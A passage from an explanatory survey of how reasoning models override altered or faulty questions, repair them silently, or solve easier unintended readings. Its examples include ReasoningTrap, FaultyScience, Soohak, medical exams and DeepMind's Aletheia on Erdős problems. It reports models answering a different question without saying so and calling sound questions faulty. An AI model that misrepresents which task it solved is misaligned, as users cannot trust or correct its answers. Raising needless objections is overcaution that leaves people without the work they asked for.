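Jang and colleagues compared models in pairs. Each pair was either a single model with its long reasoning switched off and on, or an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same family, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

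Each cell in the table gives p-pass@1 as a percentage, first with short reasoning and then with long reasoning.

| Models compared | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, off and on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
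| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 | 40.9 → 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |

Every pair did worse with long reasoning, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen3-235B lost about half its score on all three sets. Among answers to the altered AIME questions that showed understanding, its percentages correspond to 217 correct out of 470 with reasoning off and 107 out of 444 with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed on the mathematics but lost 14 points on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point on the puzzles and on MATH500. The margins of error on the AIME questions are mostly six to eight points either way, so the drops there for Gemini and DeepSeek could be chance.

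Some of the drops are smaller or disappear when measured by ordinary accuracy. On the puzzles, DeepSeek V3 beat R1 by 14.5 points in p-pass@1 but by only 3.4 points in ordinary accuracy. QwQ-32B was slightly behind Qwen2.5-32B in p-pass@1 but well ahead in ordinary accuracy, at 38.4% against 30.2%. The measures differ because p-pass@1 leaves out misreadings. V3 and Qwen2.5-32B had many more of these, and nearly all of them were wrong answers. The judge found that 80% of V3's answers and 73% of Qwen2.5-32B's showed understanding, compared with 97% or more for R1 and QwQ-32B.

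That is reasonable when the aim is to study overriding, but it can't show which model a user should choose, because the user gets a wrong answer whether the model misread the condition or overrode it. The choice of measure makes little difference for Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With long reasoning, ordinary accuracy on the puzzles fell from 64.5% to 38.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 73.3% to 52.8% for Claude.

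### How the original solution takes over

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning resembled the solution to the original problem. They split each chain of reasoning into paragraphs and compared each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. For this they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. The contamination ratio is the percentage of paragraphs closer to the original solution than to the altered one.

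Accuracy stayed about the same at ratios below roughly 40% and dropped steeply above that. So a model can spend a good part of its reasoning on the original problem and still return to the one in the prompt. In the wrong answers of reasoning models, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on. Models without long reasoning showed no consistent trend.

The 40% figure describes these data, not a tipping point that causes failure. Once a model has settled on the original problem, each further paragraph about it raises the ratio, so a high ratio may result from the failure. The measure also doesn't separate paragraphs that adopt the original solution from those that mention it to reject it.

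*Thinking Traps in Long Chain* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence that early commitments matter. Its method predicts where a chain of reasoning enters a "trap", cuts the text off before that point and restarts it. This improved results on hard mathematics and science problems without further training. Those problems were ordinary ones, so the result may not carry over to altered problems.

Computing the contamination ratio requires the solutions to both versions, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Jang and colleagues therefore looked for signs of contamination in the reasoning and described three recurring patterns.

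In "interpretation overload", the model keeps proposing new readings of a plain statement and may switch between them partway through. In one altered question, Alice knows that a red card is about to appear and must guess its colour beforehand. The question asks how many correct guesses she can expect, and the answer is one. The original question involves a series of red and black cards, and reasoning models partly reverted to it by assuming that there were two cards.

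In "input distrust", the model treats the wording as a typo, a bad translation or some other mistake, as in the Tower of Hanoi example. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) includes a case that combines distrust with a search for other readings. The question defines aₙ as the smallest positive multiple of 23 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, and the task is to count the values of n up to 1,000 for which aₙ equals aₙ₊₁. The definition doesn't depend on n, so every aₙ is 92 and the answer is 1,000. In the original AIME problem, the divisor is 2ⁿ, which makes it much harder. A small DeepSeek reasoning model wrote that the plain reading seemed "too straightforward", looked for a reading in which aₙ varies with n, and answered 902 after about 9,000 tokens.

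The same model also distrusted the wording of an unaltered competition problem. While trying to decide whether its answer should be positive or negative, it speculated that the English text had been translated from Chinese. Neither answer was correct. Input distrust evidently occurs even when a problem has no strange conditions.

In "partial instruction attention", the model focuses on some instructions, usually the last or most prominent, and neglects the rest. This is closer to missing a condition than to overriding it, so it fits the definition of reasoning rigidity less well. Jang and colleagues illustrate the patterns but don't count how often each occurs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the paired comparison is due to overriding in the strict sense.

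### Shorter reasoning and warnings

If longer reasoning makes a model more likely to revert to the original problem, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B by inserting a sentence when its reasoning reached a set number of tokens, saying that time was limited and the model had to give its solution now. They also tried three hints, one for each pattern, which told the model that the problem had no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as given.

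| Qwen3-32B with long reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 |
| Low token limit | 53.7 | 31.1 | 51.3 | 68.7 |
| Medium token limit | 44.1 | 52.2 | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| High token limit | 39.8 | 57.6 | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| Hint 1 | 45.3 | 81.4 | 46.9 | 88.8 |
| Hint 2 | 38.2 | 76.3 | 42.1 | 88.5 |
| Hint 3 | 41.2 | 74.2 | 37.8 | 90.1 |

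These are again p-pass@1 percentages. The low limit of 2,000 tokens raised the score on the altered AIME questions by 20 points but lowered the score on the original questions by 44 points, because those need long calculations. Even the high limit of 10,000 tokens lowered the score on the originals by 18 points. A fixed limit is therefore useful only to someone who already knows that the question is easier than it looks.

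The hints worked better than the paper's discussion suggests. The first hint added 12 points on both altered sets, with no loss on either original set. On the altered AIME questions, it brought Qwen3-32B back to about the level it had reached with long reasoning switched off (45.1). Jang and colleagues instead stress that the model kept using familiar patterns and that some hints harmed performance on the originals. The first hint was only a partial remedy, since more than half of the answers that showed understanding were still wrong.

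Lee and colleagues tested similar measures in early 2026 on a cleaned-up version of ReasoningTrap. They removed near-duplicates and questions with ambiguous or ill-defined answers, which reduced the mathematics set from 84 questions to 52 and the puzzle set from 80 to 33. They used small open models and measured ordinary accuracy.

The hint added "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret." to the prompt. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on the altered mathematics problems from 56.5% to 67.7% but did not help a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, which went from 48.1% to 47.7%.

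Lee and colleagues got worse results from early stopping than Jang and colleagues did. They ended the reasoning when the model's internal state changed sharply and it was also very confident about the next token. The DeepSeek model's score on the altered mathematics fell from 48.1% to 33.1%, while Qwen3-4B's stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that high confidence at such a moment often means the model has committed to a wrong line of reasoning, so stopping there prevents it from correcting the mistake.

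The proposed method interrupts the model's reasoning without ending it. When the model's internal state reverses direction, a program inserts an instruction to check whether the new direction is "valid and grounded in the text". If the model seems to be returning to an earlier state, the program inserts a different sentence about being stuck in a loop. This raised the DeepSeek model's score from 48.1% to 54.6% on the altered mathematics and from 40.0% to 44.2% on the puzzles. Qwen3-4B gained only about two points on the mathematics, far less than it gained from the hint.

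Some faulty questions seem to have survived this second round of filtering. In one failure that Lee and colleagues describe, a two-gallon bucket of milk leaks so that (2/3)ⁿ gallons remain after n miles. But when n is zero, the formula gives one gallon, not two. In its reasoning, the model identified this mismatch, then doubled the formula and answered 16/27 instead of 8/27. Another question describes residents who own exactly three of four things and then states that they own all four. It is hard to call a model rigid for departing from wording that contradicts itself.

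### Whether longer reasoning helps or hurts

The paired comparison seems to conflict with the altered-puzzle results of Malek and colleagues, in which the four reasoning models scored highest. But those models differed from the others in many ways besides reasoning. o1 was newer than GPT-4o and also better at the original puzzles, so its 40-point lead on the altered ones can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3, Gemini and Claude each with reasoning on and off, which is a much closer comparison. Malek and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand and had people mark the answers. They counted every error, including misreadings, so a reasoning model could score higher overall by misreading fewer conditions, even if it overrode more of them.

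Jang and colleagues' data also include a case where more reasoning helped. OpenAI lets users set o4-mini's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. On the altered MATH500 questions, o4-mini's p-pass@1 rose from 39.1 at low effort to 51.8 at medium and 53.5 at high. On the altered AIME questions, it rose from 31.3 at low effort to 42.0 at medium, then fell to 36.9 at high. The main comparison used the low-effort scores, so it understated how well o4-mini can do.

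Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied the length of reasoning more systematically. Some of their questions were trivial but worded like famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The researchers asked for different amounts of reasoning and compared accuracy with the length the models actually produced.

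Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. They typically began by noting that the problem resembled the Birthday Paradox or another well-known problem, then tried to apply that problem's solution. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. Adding irrelevant mathematical statements to the prompt tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. This is strong evidence that familiarity caused the errors, since irrelevant statements would normally make a question harder.

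Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not always reduce accuracy. Models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, and results varied by model and task. In one test, models had to count the fruits or animals mentioned in a prompt that also contained unrelated snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4 fell from near-perfect accuracy to about 80% with longer reasoning, while o3 improved when the researchers asked it to reason for longer.

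Other studies also found that step-by-step reasoning can help or hurt. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models on following instructions and found that such reasoning lowered their accuracy. It helped with requirements such as formatting and exact wording, but led models to neglect simple constraints or add unnecessary material. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking, where a model revisits its own steps, hurt on factual questions but helped on arithmetic with altered rules. By default, the models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic. The arithmetic result is more relevant here because the usual procedure gives the wrong answer in that task too.

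Longer reasoning may give a model more chances both to correct a habitual answer and to reason its way back to one, which would reconcile these results. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the question. Qwen3 on ReasoningTrap is the clearest case of harm, while o4-mini's results show that the harm isn't inevitable. The error doesn't require long reasoning, since the nine models tested by Fascendini and colleagues answered without it and still did far worse on altered riddles than on real ones.

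Almost all direct evidence on overriding comes from models released in the first half of 2025 or earlier. The project page for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* lists only the original 2025 version, and the largest model Lee and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters. For newer frontier models, the closest comparison is Tang's test of everyday trick questions. Extended reasoning helped slightly overall in that test, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on how much of a sentence a word applies to. There were only five questions of that kind, so a single one could account for the loss.

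## Repairing a faulty question without saying so

A model that dismisses odd wording as a typo will sometimes be right. People drop words, mistype numbers and forget to define symbols, and a model that took every prompt literally would be less useful to them. The case for repairing faulty questions rests on four premises:

- People make mistakes in their questions.
- Someone who has made a mistake usually wants an answer to the intended question, not the posed one.
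- A model can often tell what the intended question was.
- Repairing the question takes less of the person's time than asking about it.

Even experts make mistakes when they write questions. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new mathematics problems from mathematicians and students, and had to correct 87 of the submissions. People usually want the intended question answered, although a teacher proofreading an exam would rather hear about the mistake. For a small slip in a short question, a good guess is also quicker than asking what the person meant.

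The premise that a model can tell when a question contains a mistake is much weaker. In the rabbit problem from Jang and colleagues, the model guessed that "permanently infertile" meant temporarily infertile, and nothing in the prompt supported that guess. Whether a repair is reasonable depends on how likely the supposed mistake is.

Even if all four premises hold, they support repairing the question but not leaving the repair unmentioned. An unannounced repair is a silent substitution even when the model guesses correctly, because the reply doesn't show which question it answers. The person therefore doesn't know there is a guess to check. Adding a sentence such as "I've assumed that this matrix is A" would keep almost all the benefit of the repair and let the person correct a wrong guess.

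### How likely is a slip?

Researchers who study language describe this kind of guesswork with the noisy-channel model. A listener treats the words as evidence of what the speaker meant, because the speaker may have misspoken. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which m is a possible message and u is what the person actually said or wrote:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

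P(m) is how likely the message was to begin with, and P(u | m) is how likely someone conveying that message is to use those words. People seem to read roughly this way. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) found that the formula helps predict how acceptable people find sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine at first but make no sense.

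The following numbers are invented to show how the formula applies to an altered puzzle. Suppose that 98% of people who write something like this puzzle mean the familiar version, and the other 2% mean the altered version and type it correctly. Suppose also that someone who means the familiar version accidentally types this exact altered text one time in 1,000.

Out of 100,000 such people, 2,000 mean the altered puzzle and write it. Of the 98,000 who mean the familiar version, 98 write the altered text by mistake. So of the 2,098 people who send this text, 2,000 mean what it says:

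0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02 / 0.02098 ≈ 95%

A model that relied on the 98% alone would answer the familiar version and be wrong about 19 times out of 20. People made the opposite mistake in Kahneman and Tversky's Tom W. experiment, where they relied on the description and neglected how common each field of study was.

The result changes a great deal with the slip rate:

| How often a slip produces exactly this text | Chance that the person means the altered version |
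|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 67.1% |
| 1 in 49 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 29.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 16.9% |

With these numbers, the familiar version is the better guess only if the slip happens more than once in 49 times. That threshold depends on the starting percentage. If only one person in 1,000 meant the altered version, a slip rate of one in 1,000 would make the two readings about equally likely.

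The slip rate covers only slips that produce this exact text, so it's easy to overestimate. The altered chameleon puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Suppose one person in 100 mistypes a digit somewhere in the puzzle's three numbers. There are six digits, and each could become any of nine others, so if all 54 errors were equally likely, this one would occur about once in 5,400 times. At that rate, the altered reading would still be about 99% likely. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since 15 is also the next number in the puzzle and people sometimes repeat a number when copying.

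"Permanently infertile" is a much clearer case, because nobody accidentally types two extra words that fit the grammar and change the problem coherently. If such an accident happened once in a million times, the literal reading would be more than 99.99% likely.

*Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, a 2026 essay by the mathematician Igor Rivin, describes a prompt with a similar gap. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models on people's ratings. The prompt asks for the order of the monodromy group of dY/dz = AY, followed by the word "where" and a giant matrix. (A monodromy group describes how the solutions of an equation change along loops around its singular points.) The prompt's writer apparently forgot to put "A =" before the matrix.

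Almost nobody would leave A undefined on purpose, so the question has no serious literal reading, and the only choice is between repairs. Rivin points out that the matrix could be log A or A² instead, but agrees that it is probably A. He objects that frontier models fill in the definition without saying so and compute an answer. He reports that the answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but doesn't say how often, or whether the wrong answers came from the repair or from the calculation.

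In *A model of rational interlocutors*, the chance of a slip also depends on how reliable the speaker is. A hurried message is more likely to contain a slip than a reviewed exam question. Someone testing a model with altered puzzles nearly always means the altered version, but the model usually can't detect that it is being tested.

### Rivin's evidence from research mathematics

Rivin also gave nine models a question about "stable pairs", a term from algebraic geometry. The question describes a family of these pairs on a curve and asks for the dimension of a fibre of the "natural projection" (a fibre is the set of pairs that the projection sends to the same point). Rivin lists four gaps in the question: "stable pairs" has at least three inequivalent definitions, and the prompt doesn't define the projection or state the base field or the genus of the curve. Eight models listed problems like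 these and asked for clarification. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.7 at the highest reasoning effort, called the question well-posed and answered it.

Some of the gaps may not matter, however. The prompt specifies what each pair consists of, including two numbers, r and ℓ. On one natural reading, the projection records ℓ points on the curve. When these points are distinct, choosing one direction in an r-dimensional space at each point determines a pair, and each choice takes r − 1 parameters. The answer is then ℓ(r − 1), whatever the genus or base field. The ninth model may have given this answer, but Rivin doesn't report what it answered. He takes the case as a sign that longer reasoning makes silent repair worse, but one reply to one prompt can't establish that. He also writes that other models show the same pattern, but gives no figures.

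The essay's broadest claim concerns close to 200 problems that mathematicians had written and reviewed for a commercial benchmark of research mathematics. Rivin had a separate model check whether each one was well-posed, and it flagged more than half. About a third of the flagged problems lacked something essential, such as the definition of a symbol. Half had ambiguous conventions or missing parameters, and the rest had minor typos or were vague on purpose. This would mean that at least one problem in six was impossible to answer as stated. The model that had attempted the problems never asked for clarification.

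Because a model did the flagging, the true share of faulty problems could be much lower. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested how well models find faults in problems translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models caught most of the real errors but also raised many false alarms, so people had to check the results. In Soohak, an outside organisation flagged only about 5% of a random sample of the finished collection, and some of those flags came from the evaluator's misunderstandings. Soohak is a different collection, and its researchers had already corrected many of its problems, but 5% is still far below the more than 50% that the model flagged.

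Rivin calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that no second mathematician has checked the cases where he thinks the benchmark's answer is wrong. He promised a preprint within a few weeks, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026. The essay also promotes Polya, a free tool he offers for finding and fixing such gaps before the user sends a problem to another model.

### Testing models on faulty questions

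In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,129 problems they had made faulty by slightly changing school and competition math problems. They paired each faulty version with its original. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with $800. In the faulty version, he donates three-quarters of the rest, so he ends up with −$200.

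To get full marks, a reply had to identify the fault, explain it and propose a valid fix, so repairing the question silently wasn't enough. Grok 3 with reasoning scored 89%, DeepSeek R1 82%, GPT-4o 61% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54%. A small Qwen model specialised in mathematics solved 89% of the originals but scored only 27% on the faulty versions, so a model that solves problems well may still check them poorly. Adding "Please solve these problems with criticism" to the prompt raised a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size from 44% to 67% and lowered its accuracy on the originals by only about one point.

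A low score doesn't mean that a model silently repaired the questions, because the scores don't separate silent repairs from answers to the questions as posed. A model makes a silent repair if it changes three-quarters back to a quarter and answers "$800". The reply "−$200" answers the question as posed, and arguably does so well, since people can spend more than they earn.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail to see faults or just fail to mention them. The researchers built a dataset called FaultyScience from more than 15,000 faulty science questions collected from about 100 students. They asked models to answer the questions, to answer but mention any issue that prevented a valid answer, or only to judge whether there was such an issue. The table shows how often each model identified the fault.

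| Model | Asked to answer (%) | Asked to answer, with a hint (%) | Asked whether there is a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The last column probably overstates how well the models detect faults. This comparison included no sound questions, so a model that always said "yes, there is a fault" would score 100%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Most recognised ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60–80% of the time, but also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the same models simply had to answer, they almost never asked for clarification. The highest rate was about 5%, from a Claude model. So models notice more faults than they mention, but the difference is smaller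 than the FaultyScience figures suggest. Both studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier.

One of the examples from Ahn and colleagues shows how a repair can be sensible and still leave out something important. The question gives a classifier's accuracy (95%), precision (90%) and recall (85%) on balanced data, where half the cases are positive, and asks for its F1 score. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases it finds. F1 combines the two:

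F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 0.874

GPT-4 gave this answer, but when asked whether the question had a fault, it replied correctly that the three figures can't all be true. With 85% recall, the classifier misses 15% of the positive cases, which is 7.5% of all cases, so its accuracy can't exceed 92.5%. An accuracy of 95% is also impossible with 90% precision, because recall would have to be above 100%.

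If only one of the figures is wrong, it must be the accuracy, which the F1 formula doesn't use. GPT-4's answer is probably the one the person wanted. But someone who receives only "0.874" won't learn that the accuracy is wrong and may publish it.

### Problems with no correct answer

The faults in Soohak are closer to those a mathematician might overlook. Son and colleagues tested models on 99 problems they had rejected during quality control because of contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A model got credit only if it identified the flaw, and refusing without engaging with the mathematics counted as wrong. Each model had three attempts at every problem.

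GLM-5, an open model, was best at spotting faulty problems, with an average of 49%. GPT-5 averaged 43%, Gemini 3 Pro 41%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Qwen3-235B only 3%. The difficulty of the mathematics can't be the whole reason models miss flaws, because GLM-5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro on the faulty problems but much worse on Soohak's hardest solvable ones, where it scored under 10% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30%.

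More reasoning didn't reliably help. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved more of the hard problems at least once in three attempts (26%, up from 19%) but identified fewer of the faulty ones (53%, down from 61%). In the tests by Ma and colleagues, reasoning models were generally better at finding faults, although they tended to repeat the same reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see what a model does when the correct answer isn't available. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 500 questions based on US medical licensing exams and deleted the correct option from half of them. They did the same with 490 questions from African medical schools. Although the prompt allowed models to abstain, the five models tested picked an answer to 55–81% of the US questions with no correct option and 53–82% of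 the African ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often. GPT-5.4 did so for 64% of the US questions and 68% of the African ones.

Choosing an option here often amounts to answering "Which of these is closest?" instead of "Which of these is correct?" This may sometimes be reasonable, since medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis, and one of the remaining options is still the most likely of those listed. The prompt also told models to select the best answer unless no option was appropriate. But a doctor who reads only the chosen option would not know that the correct diagnosis was missing from the list.

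A stricter prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. This lowered the average rate on both sets from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on intact questions. Grok 3's rate fell the most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but it became noticeably less accurate on intact ones.

Models also behave this way outside exams. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that were impossible to satisfy as written. The models wrote code with no valid basis in 54% of replies and refused in 31%. The other 15% included sensible repairs, such as correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could probably refuse more often without becoming too cautious.

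A model's performance on one kind of fault is a poor guide to its performance on another. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions phrased in real technical terms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, the best result, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Claude models did worse than GPT and Gemini models on both Soohak's faulty problems and the medical questions. Nonsense has no obvious repair, but a question that lacks an assumption or an exam option is still close to a normal one. These results predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so they don't show how the newest models behave.

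### When a repair is acceptable

A repair needs to be more likely than the alternatives to match what the person meant. This is true of the missing "A =" but not of "permanently infertile", where a model that announced its repair would be honest but would still give most people an answer they didn't want. If several repairs are about equally likely, the model should ask, or give an answer for each. For contradictory mathematics problems, *FlowEdit* (2026) trains models to list the different sets of mutually consistent conditions and solve the problem for each set.

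An unstated repair also matters more when the answer depends on it. One FaultyScience prompt begins "You have aquired -2 moles Magnesium" and then asks for the name of C₆H₁₂O₆. A negative amount of magnesium is impossible, but the name is glucose either way, so ignoring the error does little harm. The unclear definition of "stable pairs" matters much more, because a different definition could change the answer.

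When the answer does depend on the repair, the model should nearly always state the repair, because a short note takes so little time to read. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reading the note takes five seconds and an unnoticed wrong answer wastes an hour. The note is then worth including whenever the chance that the repair is wrong is above one in 720. In the earlier table, even with a slip rate of one in 10, there is a 17% chance that the person meant exactly what they wrote.

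A model can state a repair briefly. Another FaultyScience question asks how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill over ten years, without giving the size of a pool. The model assumed 200,000 litres, said so, and answered about 0.91. Anyone with a different pool in mind can redo the division. Ahn and colleagues list this reply as an error because they wanted models to point out the fault rather than answer from an assumption. That seems too strict for a question like this. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for open mathematical problems, is closer to the right balance. Its screening prompt tells the model to list any faults and "propose the minimal fix rather than rewriting the whole problem".

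Models can also report faults that aren't there. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026) reports an experiment in which Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to check the premises of each question. The model challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the questions with nothing wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and larger models may do better. But users who see that many false alarms will probably stop reading the warnings.

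## Solving an easier reading of an open mathematical problem

A model that repairs a faulty question departs from its wording. In research mathematics, a model may instead take an incomplete or faulty problem statement literally and prove something its author never meant to ask. The proof can be correct without solving the intended problem.

The best count of such cases comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left more than a thousand open questions in his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that Erdős sometimes stated his problems unclearly, and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. An "open" label on the site means roughly that someone looked for a published solution and didn't find one.

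### Seven hundred Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. One part of the agent writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians quickly filtered these, and specialists examined the ones that remained.

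The team could not give 12 of the solutions a definite grade, for example because the question was open-ended. The team graded the other 200 as follows.

| Grade | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a question Erdős did not mean | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 valid solutions, 50 (79%) answered the wrong question, which a referee who checked only the logic would have missed. The other 13 addressed the intended problems, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues found that checking the proofs took less time than establishing whether each solution was new and whether it addressed what Erdős had meant.

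The 79% is a share of Aletheia's valid solutions, and easier questions are overrepresented among those because they are easier to solve. Aletheia may therefore have misread a much smaller share of the problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it took an unintended easy reading of 60 problems and solved 50 of those easier versions, while it read the other 640 as intended and solved 13. It would have misread fewer than 9% of the problems, yet 79% of its valid solutions would answer the wrong question. The true rate is unknown because the published grades do not show how Aletheia read the problems it failed to solve.

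### Where the wrong readings came from

Feng and colleagues trace most of the 50 cases to prompts that left out Bloom's explanations of how his site uses certain technical terms. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g into a new one. Additive convolution adds up f(a) × g(b) over all pairs of positive whole numbers with a + b = n. Dirichlet convolution does the same over all pairs with a × b = n. If f and g always equal 1, then at n = 6 the additive version gives 5 and the Dirichlet version gives 4. Both are standard, and a problem about one may be far easier than the same problem about the other.

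In other cases the statement itself was wrong. The site, or Erdős in his own papers, had miscopied or omitted something, which made the problem too easy. Feng and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 had each cause.

Much of the blame therefore lies with people. A prompt that leaves out a convention allows more than one reading, and a model that proves a flawed statement as written has answered the question it was given. Neither is clearly a silent substitution. The 50 cases show that models answered a different question from the one intended, but not necessarily that they changed the question they were given.

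The agent is still partly to blame, because it could have stated which definition it was using or answered under both, as a model can with any prompt that lacks a definition. A trivial solution to a problem that has been open for decades is also a reason to doubt the problem's wording, but Aletheia's checker approved such solutions anyway.

Unstated conventions can also make a checker reject good work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checking agent that used GPT-5.4 to examine two Aletheia proofs about semisimple Lie groups, which describe certain continuous symmetries. Mathematicians working in the setting of that problem assume, without stating it, that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. Not all such groups are linear, so a checker that does not account for the convention may treat the assumption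 as an error. For one of the proofs, the researchers added the condition to the text so that the agent would look for the real mistake.

### The missing condition in Erdős-75

Problem 75 on Bloom's site shows how hard it can be to spot a flawed statement. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them.

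The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts are all easy to colour. More exactly, for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, each part with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

Aletheia used a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. It provides graphs with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which the number of colours needed for finite parts grows as slowly as one likes. Aletheia chose a graph in which a part with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours, so a part with 65,536 points needs at most seven. Points of the same colour form an independent set, so the most common colour gives an independent set of at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) points. The divisor grows so slowly that this bound exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough, which answers the question as posed.

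The intended question also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Lambie-Hanson's theorem, as Aletheia quoted it, sets no such limit.

Another of Google DeepMind's models worked on a stronger form of the problem, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed share of the n points. Its solution, after some repairs by the researchers, shows what the missing condition would have ruled out. Each point in its graph is a pair (x, y) with x before y in some very long ordering, and a line joins (x, y) to (y, z). Tossing a coin for each element that appears in a pair, then keeping only the pairs whose first element came up heads and second came up tails, gives an independent set in any finite part of the graph. Two joined pairs are never both kept, because the element they share would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so some set of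 tosses keeps at least a quarter of them.

That argument is correct, but the ordering needs 2^ℵ₁ elements, which is more than ℵ₁. The graph is therefore too large for the intended problem.

The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the condition. He had included it in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another paper from 1995. The team learned of the omission only when it consulted outside experts. Because the flawed version was not trivial, the solution was not easy enough to reveal the omission, and it would be unfair to count this case against the agent.

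### The easiest reading and the most familiar one

A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), puts more of the responsibility on the model. It states that the model tends to misread ambiguous questions "in a way that is easiest to answer", even when that reading would be obviously unintended to an expert.

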